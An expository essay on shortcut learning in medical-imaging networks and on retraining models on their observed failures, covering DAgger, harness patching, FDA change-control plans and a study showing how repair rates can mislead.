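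They then looked for the features responsible using saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. These markers differed in style between the sources.

To test whether the markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between images. In one image without COVID-19, replacing the marker with one from a positive image raised the network's score from −13.86 to −0.01. The logistic formula converts these scores to probabilities of about one in a million and about 50%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and these swaps changed the output far less. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where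 they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the estimated chance of disease.

A member of the team told Physics World that randomness in training meant the same instructions could produce "a whole range of models", so the researchers audited hundreds of them. Shortcut learning was common across that range, so the data were a bigger problem here than an unlucky choice of random seed.

DeGrave and colleagues also argued that even testing in other hospitals can miss shortcuts. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, even in hospitals they were not trained on. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both the training and test hospitals, a network could use sex to gain accuracy in both. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real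 signs of the disease. This conclusion goes a little beyond their evidence. They showed that about half the performance disappeared in new hospitals and that shortcuts could account for some of what remained, but they did not measure how much.

It is uncertain how widely such models were used on patients. DeGrave thought wide clinical use was unlikely, but the University of Washington reports evidence that multiple hospitals deployed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. It adds that more data do not necessarily help, which makes sense because a thousand more images from the same two sources would still differ by source in the same way.

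### Agreement on the tests and agreement everywhere

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use the X-ray study to ask what would happen if a shortcut held in every hospital that researchers could test. They suggest patient positioning as a possible example. If positioning matched the diagnosis in all the available data, a model that detects the disease and a model that detects how the patient was lying or standing would make identical predictions on those data. Every accuracy figure would also be identical, because these figures are calculated from predictions and outcomes.

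Adding another hospital will expose the shortcut only if it breaks the match between illness and positioning. Otherwise, the researchers will know no more than before. They need a patient who is sick but positioned like a healthy one. If no such patient turns up by chance, they could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the positioning, or find a ward that positions sick and healthy patients the same way. Both methods require someone to suspect that positioning matters before running the test.

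A reliabilist might answer that a shortcut does no harm if it works everywhere. That is true, but tests can only establish that it has worked in the places and periods they covered. A hospital might change positioning next year when it buys a new machine. The model that detects disease would then keep working and the other would fail, even though their test records were identical.

Oh and Jin consider two models that agree with the real outcome on every possible input but differ inside. For instance, suppose one calculator multiplies by repeated addition and another looks up each product in a stored table. If both are correct for every pair of numbers they accept, an accountant has no reason to prefer one of them. But a psychologist who hoped to learn from a calculator how children multiply would get a different theory from each, and couldn't use their answers to choose between the theories.

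This second kind of difference matters for scientific explanation but does not affect reliability. Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough for prediction. They object when a scientist trains an accurate model, extracts a correct description of its workings, and concludes that nature works the same way. Even if her conclusion were true, they argue, she would have reached it by luck, because an equally accurate model with different workings would have led her to a false conclusion on equally good evidence. She needs evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

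Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes how scientists can use an opaque model without making this mistake. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric properties of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and three geometric properties accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians used these three to formulate a conjecture, which they then proved in the ordinary way. Because they used the network only to find the conjecture, its opacity did not weaken the proof. Duede thinks opacity is a serious problem when people treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, or base a high-stakes decision on it.

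Developers of practical systems usually have only the weaker sort of agreement. There are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so nobody can test a model on all of them. Two models with the same score may be like the calculators or like the disease and positioning detectors, and developers cannot tell which from the score.

Two models that agree on every input can also stop agreeing when they are retrained on the same example. Suppose one model computes a × x + b × y, with both weights at 1, and another computes c × (x + y), with c at 1. They give the same output for every x and y. When x is 1 and y is 0, both give 1, but the correct output is 2. One step of gradient descent on this example, with squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.25, raises a to 1.5 and leaves b at 1 in the first model, and raises c to 1.5 in the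 second. Both models now give 1.5 on the example. But when x is 0 and y is 1, the first still gives 1, while the second now gives 1.5. The retraining affected this other input in only one model because the two differ internally, and no test of their outputs before retraining could have revealed that difference.

### Models that people can read

If tests cannot distinguish a sound model from one that uses a shortcut, it may help to use a model whose workings people can inspect. Developers could instead train an opaque model and explain it afterwards, but Cynthia Rudin distrusts such explanations because they may misdescribe what the model does. She also regards the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a myth.

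Underspecification gives some support to her claim about accuracy. When many models do equally well, a developer who adds a requirement may still find a model that meets it without a lower score. D'Amour and colleagues make this point about constraints in general. In the invented X-ray example, someone who could read the weights would choose the model with all its weight on the patch, and its test score would be no lower. But none of the equally good models is guaranteed to be readable, and one that is may be hard to find.

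The worry about unfaithful explanations is well founded. Schuster and Boge point out that explanation methods usually simplify the model, and that many examine only its inputs and outputs. Such methods may miss features that matter in combination. Suppose a model raises an alarm when a patient has exactly one of two symptoms, and the symptoms occur independently, each in half of all patients. A method that measures the average effect of each symptom separately will give both a score of zero, even though they alone determine the alarm. A complete description of the model would avoid such errors, but for a large network it would be too long for anyone to follow. A readable explanation of an opaque model therefore has to leave something out, and it may omit the shortcut the model uses.

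Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to images than to medical records. DeGrave and colleagues could not fit a logistic regression directly to the pixels of an X-ray, because a given pixel may show a rib in one patient and a lung in the next. They first had to use a neural network to convert each image into 1,024 features. Anyone could read the regression's weights, but the features had no obvious meaning, and the regression did no better in new hospitals than the full network. For tasks like this, a developer may have to choose between an opaque model and no model until someone builds a readable one that works.

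People inspecting how a model works also need to know what would count as a fault. In the X-ray study, the saliency maps highlighted cloudy lungs and laterality markers in the same way. Oh and Jin observe that the researchers recognised the markers as a shortcut because they knew how radiologists work and where the images had come from. If the disease had been less familiar, an equally accurate map might have left them unsure which features to distrust.

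### Finding shortcuts from outside

Reliabilists can reply that wider tests often expose a shortcut without anyone examining the model's mechanism. *Elbow trauma in children* compares two models for detecting abnormalities in X-rays. They scored nearly the same on internal tests, with AUCs of 0.983 and 0.975. On an external test of 120 patients, the AUCs were 0.916 and 0.793. The weaker model wrongly flagged 32 of the 61 normal examinations, while the other wrongly flagged 12. A hospital could use these results to choose between the models without knowing why they differed.

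Researchers can also examine the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes models that each respond to one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these "detectives" can distinguish the COVID-19 images in a data set from the others, the data contain a shortcut that a diagnostic model could learn. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three data sets assembled by medical professionals. It can rule out only the properties for which someone has built a detective, so checking for laterality markers would require another one.

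Stress tests have the same limit. Discover Magazine quotes D'Amour and colleagues as calling it "a major challenge" to design tests that cover the potential failures well. The elbow study and the X-ray study both exposed failures, but when tests miss a shortcut, there is little to reveal it, because a model that passes every test looks the same whether or not it uses one.

Explanations can help testers decide what to try next if someone tests the explanations too. Schuster and Boge propose checking that a single method gives consistent explanations for relevantly similar cases, and that different methods agree with one another. They warn that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so they want each method to pass the consistency check first.

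DeGrave and colleagues tested the network more directly by swapping the laterality markers. This only required running the network on edited images, which an outsider could have done without access to its weights. The saliency maps had given them a reason to edit the markers. They conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their study supports a somewhat different requirement, that developers combine these methods with outside tests. The tests in new hospitals showed that about half the performance was missing, but the researchers would not have known what to change in the training data without the maps. The maps alone would have given them a list of suspicious regions without showing how much accuracy depended on them.

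## How retraining on observed failures works

Suppose hospitals had already been using one of the COVID-19 networks when somebody discovered that it relied on laterality markers. Its developers would probably have collected X-rays of healthy patients with the misleading marker, labelled them as healthy, and trained the network again. Most developers correct opaque models in this way. They go through roughly the following steps:

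1. Notice that the model has failed.
2. Decide what the right output would have been.
3. Find or generate similar cases.
4. Mix those cases with older training data.
5. Train the model on the mixture.
6. Test whether the new model handles the failures, and whether it still handles what the old one got right.
7. Release it and watch for the next failure.

None of these steps requires knowing how the model works inside, but the later steps depend on the first two. A failure that nobody notices goes uncorrected, and if the output labeled correct is actually wrong, training teaches the model a new mistake.

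### The loop in a production system

In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) describe a program, built by their employer Fastino Labs, that carries out the loop with little human help. The program uses a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, to diagnose and retrain much smaller models.

In one of their case studies, the small model sorted customers' requests into 30 categories, such as "flight status" and "translate". It got 84.9% of 2,999 requests from a public benchmark right, leaving 453 failures. The program could find all 453 because the benchmark supplies the correct answer for every request. A company wouldn't have these answers for real customers' requests, so it would have to rely on complaints, human reviewers or a second model acting as a judge. A customer who is sent to the wrong page may leave without complaining, and reviewers tend to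 check the model's least confident outputs, so they are likely to miss mistakes made with high confidence. Atreja and colleagues try to reduce this second problem by lowering the model's stated confidence in categories where it has often been wrong.

Not all of the benchmark's answers were correct. It labeled "tell me about today weather" as a question about when a replacement bank card would arrive. The model was marked wrong for disagreeing, and training it further to match that label would have made it worse.

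In the third step, the program grouped the failures by which categories the model had confused. Of 40 misclassified questions about flight status, the model had labeled 39 as "time", apparently because both kinds of question often begin with "how long". The program then assembled 1,254 training examples. Some were corrected failures, and others were hard negatives, which resemble a failure but have a different right answer. Hard negatives stop the model from learning that every "how long" question is about a flight.

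After training, the model got 450 of the 453 failures right, a repair rate of 99.3%. The program also checked for regressions, cases that the old model handled correctly and the new one did not, and found one among 198 requests. It then added 17 examples aimed at the remaining failures, but the repair rate dropped to 98.5%, so it went back to the previous version. The whole run took an hour and cost about $3.48.

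The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement in accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two figures aren't comparable. The first is a share of all requests, while the second is a share of the failures, whose corrections were in the training data. The second figure therefore shows that the model could learn the corrections, but not how it would do on new requests. The regression test was also small. One regression in 198 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, retraining would have broken about 70 of the 2,546 answers that the old model had got right.

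Atreja and colleagues also tested retraining on unreliable failure logs. They simulated three rounds of use of a model that solves school mathematics problems, and corrupted 15%, 25% and then 40% of the records. In one corrupted problem, "bought" had become "didn't buy", but the recorded answer still assumed the purchase. With a simple procedure that retrained on everything, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% in the first round and ended at 64.7%. The program, which tried to exclude the corrupted records, raised accuracy from 75.9% to 81.2%. It had an advantage in this comparison because it could reject a bad new version, while the simple procedure had to release every version.

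In a second, more informative comparison, every record had a correct answer attached, even the corrupted ones. Training on all the records, with 40% corruption, gave 64.4% accuracy on 572 test problems. Training on the program's selection gave 72.2%, but training on clean problems alone, without any logged failures, gave 71.2%. That one-point difference is about six problems, too few to show that either method was better. Atreja and colleagues suggest that training on harmless noise such as typos made their model more robust, but on the noisy test problems that model did slightly worse than the one trained on clean problems. In this experiment, most of the benefit seems to have come from leaving out bad records.

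### Why correcting one case changes others

When developers mix failures with ordinary examples, the fitting procedure minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = (1 − w) × average loss on ordinary cases + w × average loss on failures

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Developers can set it directly or get the same effect by repeating the failures in the training data.

A toy version of the request sorter shows what the weight does. Suppose it looks only at whether a request contains "how long" and whether it contains "flight". It adds a to the score for the first and b for the second. A positive score means "flight status" and a negative one means "time". At the start, a is −1 and b is 0:

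- "How long until noon?" scores −1, which is right.
- "How long is the flight?" also scores −1, but should score +1.

Suppose the developer retrains on the flight question alone (w = 1), with squared error as the loss. Both features are present in that question, so every step raises a and b by the same amount, until a is 0 and b is 1. The flight question now scores +1. But the noon question also depends on a, so its score is now 0, which gives no answer, even though the developer didn't retrain on it.

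If the noon question is also in the training data, with a target of −1, only a = −1 and b = 2 fit both questions. Training eventually reaches these values with any weight strictly between 0 and 1, and the weight affects only how quickly.

The weight matters much more if the model has no "flight" feature and so cannot tell the two questions apart. It must then give both questions the same score a, and the loss is lowest at a = 2w − 1. With w at 0.1, the score is −0.8, so the noon question is right and the flight question is still wrong. With w at 0.9, the score is +0.8, so the flight question is right and the noon question is wrong. Raising the weight cannot make both answers right, because both questions always get the same score.

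More generally, a small training step on a failure changes the output on any other case by an amount roughly proportional to

step size × w × error on the failure × overlap

The overlap between two outputs is the product of their sensitivities to a parameter, summed over all parameters. In the toy model, the flight question has an overlap of 2 with itself and 1 with the noon question, so the flight question's score rose by 2 and the noon question's rose by 1. In a large neural network, nobody can tell by reading the parameters which of the possible inputs overlap with a given failure, so developers have to look for regressions by running tests.

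### Replaying older data

The noon question also shows why developers mix in older examples, a practice called replay. Without them, the loss function doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at old tasks as it fits the new cases. Researchers call this decline catastrophic forgetting. Atreja and colleagues reserve 10–20% of the new training set for examples from the old one. They also restart from the original base model each time instead of continuing from the latest version. Each version then depends only on its own data set, so undoing a bad update is easy.

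If developers no longer have the older data, for instance because a hospital had to delete patient records, they can run the old model on ordinary inputs, record its outputs, and train the new model to reproduce them. Developers of language models often use a related method, penalizing the new model when its next-word probabilities move far from the old model's. Both methods preserve the old model's mistakes along with its abilities, so developers have to keep either method from undoing the correction.

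Replay protects only the kinds of cases in its sample. If a hospital's replay sample has no patients with a rare blood disorder, retraining can make the model worse for such patients. A regression test drawn from the same records would probably miss the decline.

### Hard-example mining

Retraining on failures comes partly from work on face detection in the 1990s. A face detector moves a small window over a picture and classifies the contents at each position as a face or a non-face. Developers could easily collect pictures of faces, but a non-face can be anything else. A photograph of 320 by 240 pixels contains more than 66,000 windows of 20 by 20 pixels, and most of them are useless for training because the detector already rejects them.

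In *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade trained a neural network to detect faces, ran it, added its false detections to the training set as examples of non-faces, and continued training. This saved them from picking by hand a set of examples that covered every kind of non-face. They credited the approach to Sung and Poggio's *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection* (1994). Researchers now call this approach hard-example mining.

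The method works well for false alarms because they take almost no work to identify. If a picture of a landscape contains no people, every face the detector finds in it is a mistake. Missed faces are harder to collect because somebody has to go through the pictures and mark where the faces are.

### Correcting a learner where its mistakes lead

When a model steers a car, a bad turn changes what it sees next, whereas a face detector's mistake in one picture doesn't affect the next picture. Developers often train a model that steers, called a policy, by imitation. They record the situations an expert met and the action the expert took in each, then fit the model to predict the action.

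Expert drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back. A policy trained on them that drifts there is in an unfamiliar situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The developer trains a first policy on the expert's recordings and lets it act. The expert then labels every situation the policy got into with the action the policy should have taken. The developer adds these labelled situations to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as saying whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done.

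The advantage of DAgger depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, and that a plain imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in situations like the expert's. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T wrong steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected total is roughly

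ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

Now suppose the learner has practised in the situations its own mistakes produce, and errs with probability ε there too. Suppose also that an expert who took over after any single mistake could limit the extra cost to u steps. To bound the total, Ross and colleagues compare runs in which the learner acts first and the expert finishes. Giving the learner one more step adds at most u × ε to the expected cost. After T such additions the learner is doing the whole task, so the total is at most

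u × T × ε

which only doubles when the task gets twice as long. With ε at 0.001 and u at 3, the expected numbers of wrong steps are:

| Steps in the task | Every step after a mistake is wrong | Each mistake costs at most 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 1.2 |

(The middle column counts only one first mistake per run, so it comes out slightly below εT²/2.)

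The result for DAgger has several conditions. The expert has to be able to label any situation the learner reaches. Mistakes have to be recoverable, because if one early mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Some policy of the chosen kind has to do well on the combined data, or ε will not be small. The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T. It guarantees only that one of the policies produced is good, so the developer has to test them to find it.

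Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, which added about one lap of new data per round, the policy had stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get free. The DAgger policies got stuck during training and learned to escape. The policies in both games were simple linear models. Falling off the track did no harm, but a developer working with real cars could not let early policies make mistakes so freely.

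*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that plain imitation can also have errors that grow only in proportion to T. This holds when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy can represent the expert and uses the same parameters at every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run then depends on the number of demonstrations, not on the length of the run. Even if a departure makes all T steps wrong, the expected total error therefore grows only in proportion to T. Under these conditions, DAgger has no guaranteed advantage without further assumptions, although Foster and colleagues think it probably helps in practice.

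Plain imitation can do much worse when actions are continuous, like steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is simple. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a better learning procedure cannot prevent this, which is a reason to change the data developers collect.

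### Robots, cars and language models

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls DAgger a standard method for reducing compounding errors, and applies a variant, HG-DAgger, to robot policies. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes control when it is about to go wrong, and the developer then trains the policy on what the person did. The method is more practical than asking an expert to label every moment of a recording.

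The same idea works for cars with a safety driver. When the driver takes over, the car's logs record that something was wrong and what a competent person did about it, which covers the first two steps of the loop. The correction is only as good as the driver's judgement, and a driver who doesn't see a hazard provides neither a sign of failure nor a correction. Once a company removes the driver, it has to find the failures in its recordings and decide afterwards what the car should have done.

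After a language model is first trained on large amounts of text, developers train it further on examples or ratings of the behaviour they want, a stage called post-training. Some developers now generate failures instead of waiting for users to run into them. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained an auditor model to produce pictures and questions that a target model would answer differently from a group of other models. In 20,000 attempts, 91.1% of the auditor's questions exposed a genuine error, compared with 21.4% before the auditor was trained. Liu and colleagues then mixed such questions into the target's original training data, partly to keep it from overfitting to isolated examples. A small model's score on questions about diagrams rose from 76.0% to 85.3%.

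To train the auditor, Liu and colleagues treat the answer that the other models agree on as correct. They assume that the target is rarely right when all the others are wrong. This makes corrections easy to obtain, but mistakes that all the models share go undetected. If every model misreads a clock in the same way, the auditor is not trained to flag the error, and if only the target reads the clock correctly, its answer is marked wrong.

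The system in *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (Song, Razdan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on new examples based on observed failures, rather than on the failures themselves. It takes 50 errors from a held-out set, sorts them into two to ten groups, and has a large language model describe what each group has in common. It then generates training examples to match the descriptions, and a different model checks the quality of the examples. Song and colleagues report an average gain of 32% over ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) with 1,000 examples. Nearly all of this came from one four-option multiple-choice test, where the score rose from 24.2%, about the level of guessing, to 51.2%. Scores on the other three tests rose by 2 to 3.2 percentage points.

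### Changing the software around the model

Developers can also correct a system without retraining the model. In another of Atreja and colleagues' case studies, a model that picks out names of people and places in text was finding far too many. Their program retrained the model, but also raised the confidence required to accept a name from the usual 0.5 to 0.99. Raising this threshold changes what the system reports without changing the model's parameters.

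*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach much further. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a search page or a database. The surrounding software, called the harness, controls what the model sees and passes on its actions. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to read an agent's failures and write a patch, which is code that changes the harness. A patch can give the agent extra information at the start of a task or before a decision, rewrite or block an action, and help the agent recover when it gets stuck.

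In one experiment, the patch-writing model was given ten failures from each of three benchmarks (online shopping, household tasks described in text, and database queries) and wrote one patch per benchmark. On the 1,270 remaining tasks, the patches raised the agent's success rate by an average of 8.9 percentage points over three repetitions, without changing the agent's model. Two much larger general-purpose models, given the same failures, wrote patches that lowered the success rate by an average of 4.3 and 0.4 points. Ten failures per benchmark were therefore enough only for the specialized model, which Shao and colleagues had already trained on roughly 1,000 examples of good patches and about 1,500 batches of failures.

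They also compared patching with fine-tuning the agent. In this comparison, the patch-writing model saw failures from the same tasks on which they measured success:

| | Household tasks | Shopping | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40.6% | 31.2% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Patched | 53.2% | 42.2% | 65.3% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 71.2% | 42.6% | 63.7% | 59.2% |
| Both | 84.0% | 43.0% | 65.7% | 64.2% |

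Patching did about as well as fine-tuning on shopping and databases, but much less well on household tasks. The two methods worked best together.

A patch is useful to anyone responsible for an opaque system because developers can read its code, test it separately, and remove it without leaving any trace in the model. But a patch can also cause regressions, as in household tasks that required finding and moving two objects, where the agent's success rate fell from 47.5% to 39.3% with the patch. A patch also has to detect when to intervene from the agent's inputs and actions, which is easier for a badly formed database query than for a misread X-ray.

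### Approving changes in advance

A retrained model's lack of a track record is also a legal problem for makers of medical devices. In the United States, a maker that significantly changes a device normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it again, which would make retraining a diagnostic model every few months slow and expensive.

Congress created an alternative in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. A maker can submit a plan for future changes along with the device itself. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts:

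- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner;
- a protocol for making them, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the performance it must reach;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

If a retrained model misses the performance targets, the maker should not release it under the plan. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so a maker could not use a plan for a device that detects pneumonia to add cancer detection.

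In the plan, the maker commits to the later steps of the loop, and the FDA can examine those commitments before anyone knows what the failures will be. The maker must choose the test before seeing the retrained model's results, so it can't pick one because the new model happens to pass it. The plan is less useful for a failure that nobody expected. If the repair needs a kind of change that the plan doesn't describe, the maker may have to go back to the FDA, and patients may meanwhile depend on a model with a known fault.

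## Whether retraining repairs the cause or only the observed cases

Retraining a model on its failures can have three degrees of success:

1. The model handles the observed cases.
2. It also handles similar cases, which the developer collected in the same way but kept out of training.
3. It no longer has the underlying cause of the failures, so other cases with the same cause improve too, even if they are worded differently or look unrelated.

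Each outcome needs its own test. Suppose developers retrain one of the COVID-19 networks on 500 X-rays of healthy patients that carry the misleading laterality marker. They can test for the first outcome by running the retrained network on those 500 images, but a network that had memorised them would pass. They need X-rays of other healthy patients with the same marker to tell the second outcome from the first. A network could pass that test too by ignoring this one marker while still using arrows and the position of the shoulders, so testing for the third outcome would require images in which those other cues are misleading.

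Developers have no reason to run the third test, which changes the position of the shoulders, if they think the network's only fault is its use of the marker. But if they think the network has learned to recognise where an image came from, they have to test every difference between the sources that they can think of.

The model that sorted customers' requests had the corrections in its training data, so its 99.3% repair rate measures only the first outcome. Other researchers have studied more than that outcome.

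### Wrong labels among the failures

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, retrained a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. They generated 2.5 million pairs of yes-or-no questions from existing descriptions of photographs. The two questions in a pair are about the same picture but differ in one detail and have opposite answers, such as "Is the car above the skateboard?" and "Is the car below the skateboard?" The model had to answer both correctly to pass, so always answering yes would fail every pair. It failed 22.2% of the pairs overall and 53.7% of those about spatial relations.

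One of the two researchers then checked 100 failures by hand. Only 45 were clear mistakes by the model. In 37, the picture contradicted the stored answer, and the other 18 were ambiguous.

Label errors can make up much of a failure log even when few labels in the data are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have the wrong stored answer, and a model answers 90% of all questions correctly. It fails 95 of the 950 questions with correct labels. It also answers 45 of the 50 mislabelled questions correctly, but these are scored as failures. Label errors therefore account for 45 of the 140 recorded failures, or 32%. If the model improves to 98%, it fails only 19 of the correctly labelled questions but is marked wrong on 49 of the mislabelled ones, so label errors account for 72% of the log. An unchecked list of failures therefore becomes less reliable as the model improves.

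Qi and Wang filtered their failures with three commercial AI models, which answered each question from the picture without seeing the stored answer. They kept a pair only if a majority agreed with both stored answers, and this removed two-thirds of the 45,430 failures they checked. On the 100 failures from the audit, the filter rejected 36 of the 37 with wrong labels, but it also rejected a third of the genuine mistakes. (These figures may flatter the filter, because the researchers had used the same 100 cases to calibrate it.)

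### Why the repair rate misleads

They retrained the model on 12,000 verified pairs, mixed with an equal number of replay examples. On 1,500 other verified failures, which involved different pictures, it then got 82.8% right, compared with 10.0% before retraining. The original model probably got some of its own failures right because the test used a slightly different instruction. This was clearly the second outcome for the repair.

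But a program could pass much of this test without looking at the pictures. Qi and Wang trained simple classifiers on the text of the questions alone, and these got 73.2% of the held-out failures right. For example, always answering yes to singular counting questions like "Is there exactly one toilet?" and no to plural ones like "Are there exactly six toilets?" solves 78.7% of the counting pairs. The retrained model had learned some of these cues. When the researchers replaced each picture with a black one, the retrained model still got 47.5% of the pairs right, while the original model got 1.9%.

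The test also had almost no room for regressions, because it consisted of cases that the original model had got wrong. Overall accuracy depends on both kinds of change:

new accuracy = old accuracy × (1 − regression rate) + (1 − old accuracy) × repair rate

To measure both, the researchers drew 747 pairs regardless of whether the model failed them. One of them labelled these from the pictures alone, without seeing the stored answers or the model's. The original model got 87.4% right. Retraining repaired 73.8% of its errors and broke 4.9% of its correct answers, so the new accuracy was

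0.874 × 0.951 + 0.126 × 0.738 = 0.924

or 92.4%. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the rise from 10.0% to 82.8% suggests. Since the original model was already right about most pairs, a regression rate of 10.6% would have cancelled the whole gain.

The researchers also trained a version on failures without filtering out wrong labels. It repaired 76.0% of the held-out failures, only slightly fewer than the filtered version. On the randomly chosen pairs, however, it broke 17.6% of the correct answers, and its accuracy fell to 80.8%, below that of the original model. By the formula above, it must still have repaired about 70% of the original errors. Judged only by repair rates, both versions would have looked successful, although the filtered version was better than the original model and the unfiltered one was worse. The standard benchmarks that the researchers used during development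 did not reveal the problem either, since the two versions scored within 0.7 points of each other on every benchmark reported.

### A gain on spatial relations and a loss on negation

The results differed greatly between kinds of question:

| Test | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out failures | 10.0% | 82.8% |
| Held-out failures, reworded | 25.1% | 75.4% |
| Randomly chosen pairs | 87.4% | 92.4% |
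| – spatial relations | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| – negation, object present | 89.3% | 93.6% |
| – negation, object absent | 88.0% | 65.9% |
| Choosing between two pictures | 74.3% | 49.6% |

On spatial relations, the original model had the most trouble telling above from below. Its accuracy on those pairs rose from 42.9% to 95.6% after retraining. On spatial questions whose wording suggested the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 97.5%, so the retrained model must have been using the picture.

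For negation, by contrast, the retrained model got 88.9% of the held-out failures right, but its accuracy on randomly chosen negation pairs fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. The correct answer to a question like "Is there no dog in the picture?" is no if there is a dog and yes if there isn't. About 94% of the negation pairs in the training data concerned objects that were present, and Qi and Wang infer that the model learned to answer from the wording, as if the object were present. The held-out failures had the same imbalance, with 281 pairs about present objects and 19 about absent ones, so answering this way barely lowered the repair rate. About half the negation pairs in the random sample concerned absent objects, so it caused many more errors there.

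Retraining raised the model's accuracy on negated questions by 4.3 points when the object was present and lowered it by 22.1 points when the object was absent, so whether the model got worse at negation overall depends on what people ask it. If fewer than about 16% of users' negated questions concerned absent objects, its overall accuracy on negation would have risen. This can't be worked out from the repair rate, which combines the two kinds of question in whatever proportion they occurred among the failures.

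A control experiment raises doubts about whether the model improved because it was trained on failures specifically. The researchers trained another version on verified pairs picked at random, most of which the original model already got right. It scored 92.0% on the random test, compared with 92.8% for the matching version trained on failures, a difference small enough to be chance. Training on failures did produce a repair rate 8.5 points higher on a final set of held-out failures. But any well-labelled examples of the same kinds would apparently have produced nearly all of the improvement on ordinary questions. The comparison rests on a single training run, so it would be worth repeating before anyone stops collecting failures.

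### New wording, new photographs and an untrained task

The spatial repair partly reached the third outcome. When Qi and Wang paraphrased the randomly chosen spatial questions, the retrained model's accuracy dropped from 96.8% to 87.3%, still far above the original model's 62.0%. On the held-out failures, rewording cut the spatial repair rate from 92.9% to 76.8%. Some of the repair was therefore specific to the phrasing in the training data. The failures also depended partly on their phrasing, since the original model answered a quarter of all the held-out failures correctly once they were reworded.

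The researchers also tested both models on photographs from an unrelated collection. For photographs showing one object under another, they asked whether the first was under the second and, separately, whether it was on it. The original model got both questions right for 84.5% of these photographs, and the retrained model for only 26.4%. The retrained model almost always answered yes to the "under" question, but for 70.3% of the photographs it also answered yes to the "on" question. But when it had to choose between four captions for the same photographs, it picked the right one every time. Retraining had evidently left the model able to recognise the relation but changed how it answered yes-or-no questions containing particular words. This result would be hard to explain if the original fault had been a single confusion about vertical position and retraining had removed it.

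The retrained model also got much worse at a task that the repair did not concern. Each model saw two pictures that differed in one spatial relation and had to say which matched a caption, then which matched the opposite caption. The original model got both captions right in 74.3% of cases, and the retrained model in 49.6%. The original usually described both pictures before answering, while the retrained model just answered "First" or "Second" and often chose the same picture for both captions. Asking it to describe the pictures first recovered 10.7 points on average, so the missing descriptions explain only part of the drop.

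The corrected failures did not cause this drop, because a version trained only on the replay examples, which the researchers had included to protect older abilities, fell to 48.4%. Leaving out replay would not have solved the problem, since a version without it lost between 8 and 15 points on three other benchmarks. The researchers next added two-picture examples to the replay data. In the first run, accuracy recovered fully, to 76.0%. Four more runs that differed only in the random seed gained between 2.6 and 12.1 points and did not recover fully, so a developer who had stopped after the first run would have wrongly reported the problem as solved.

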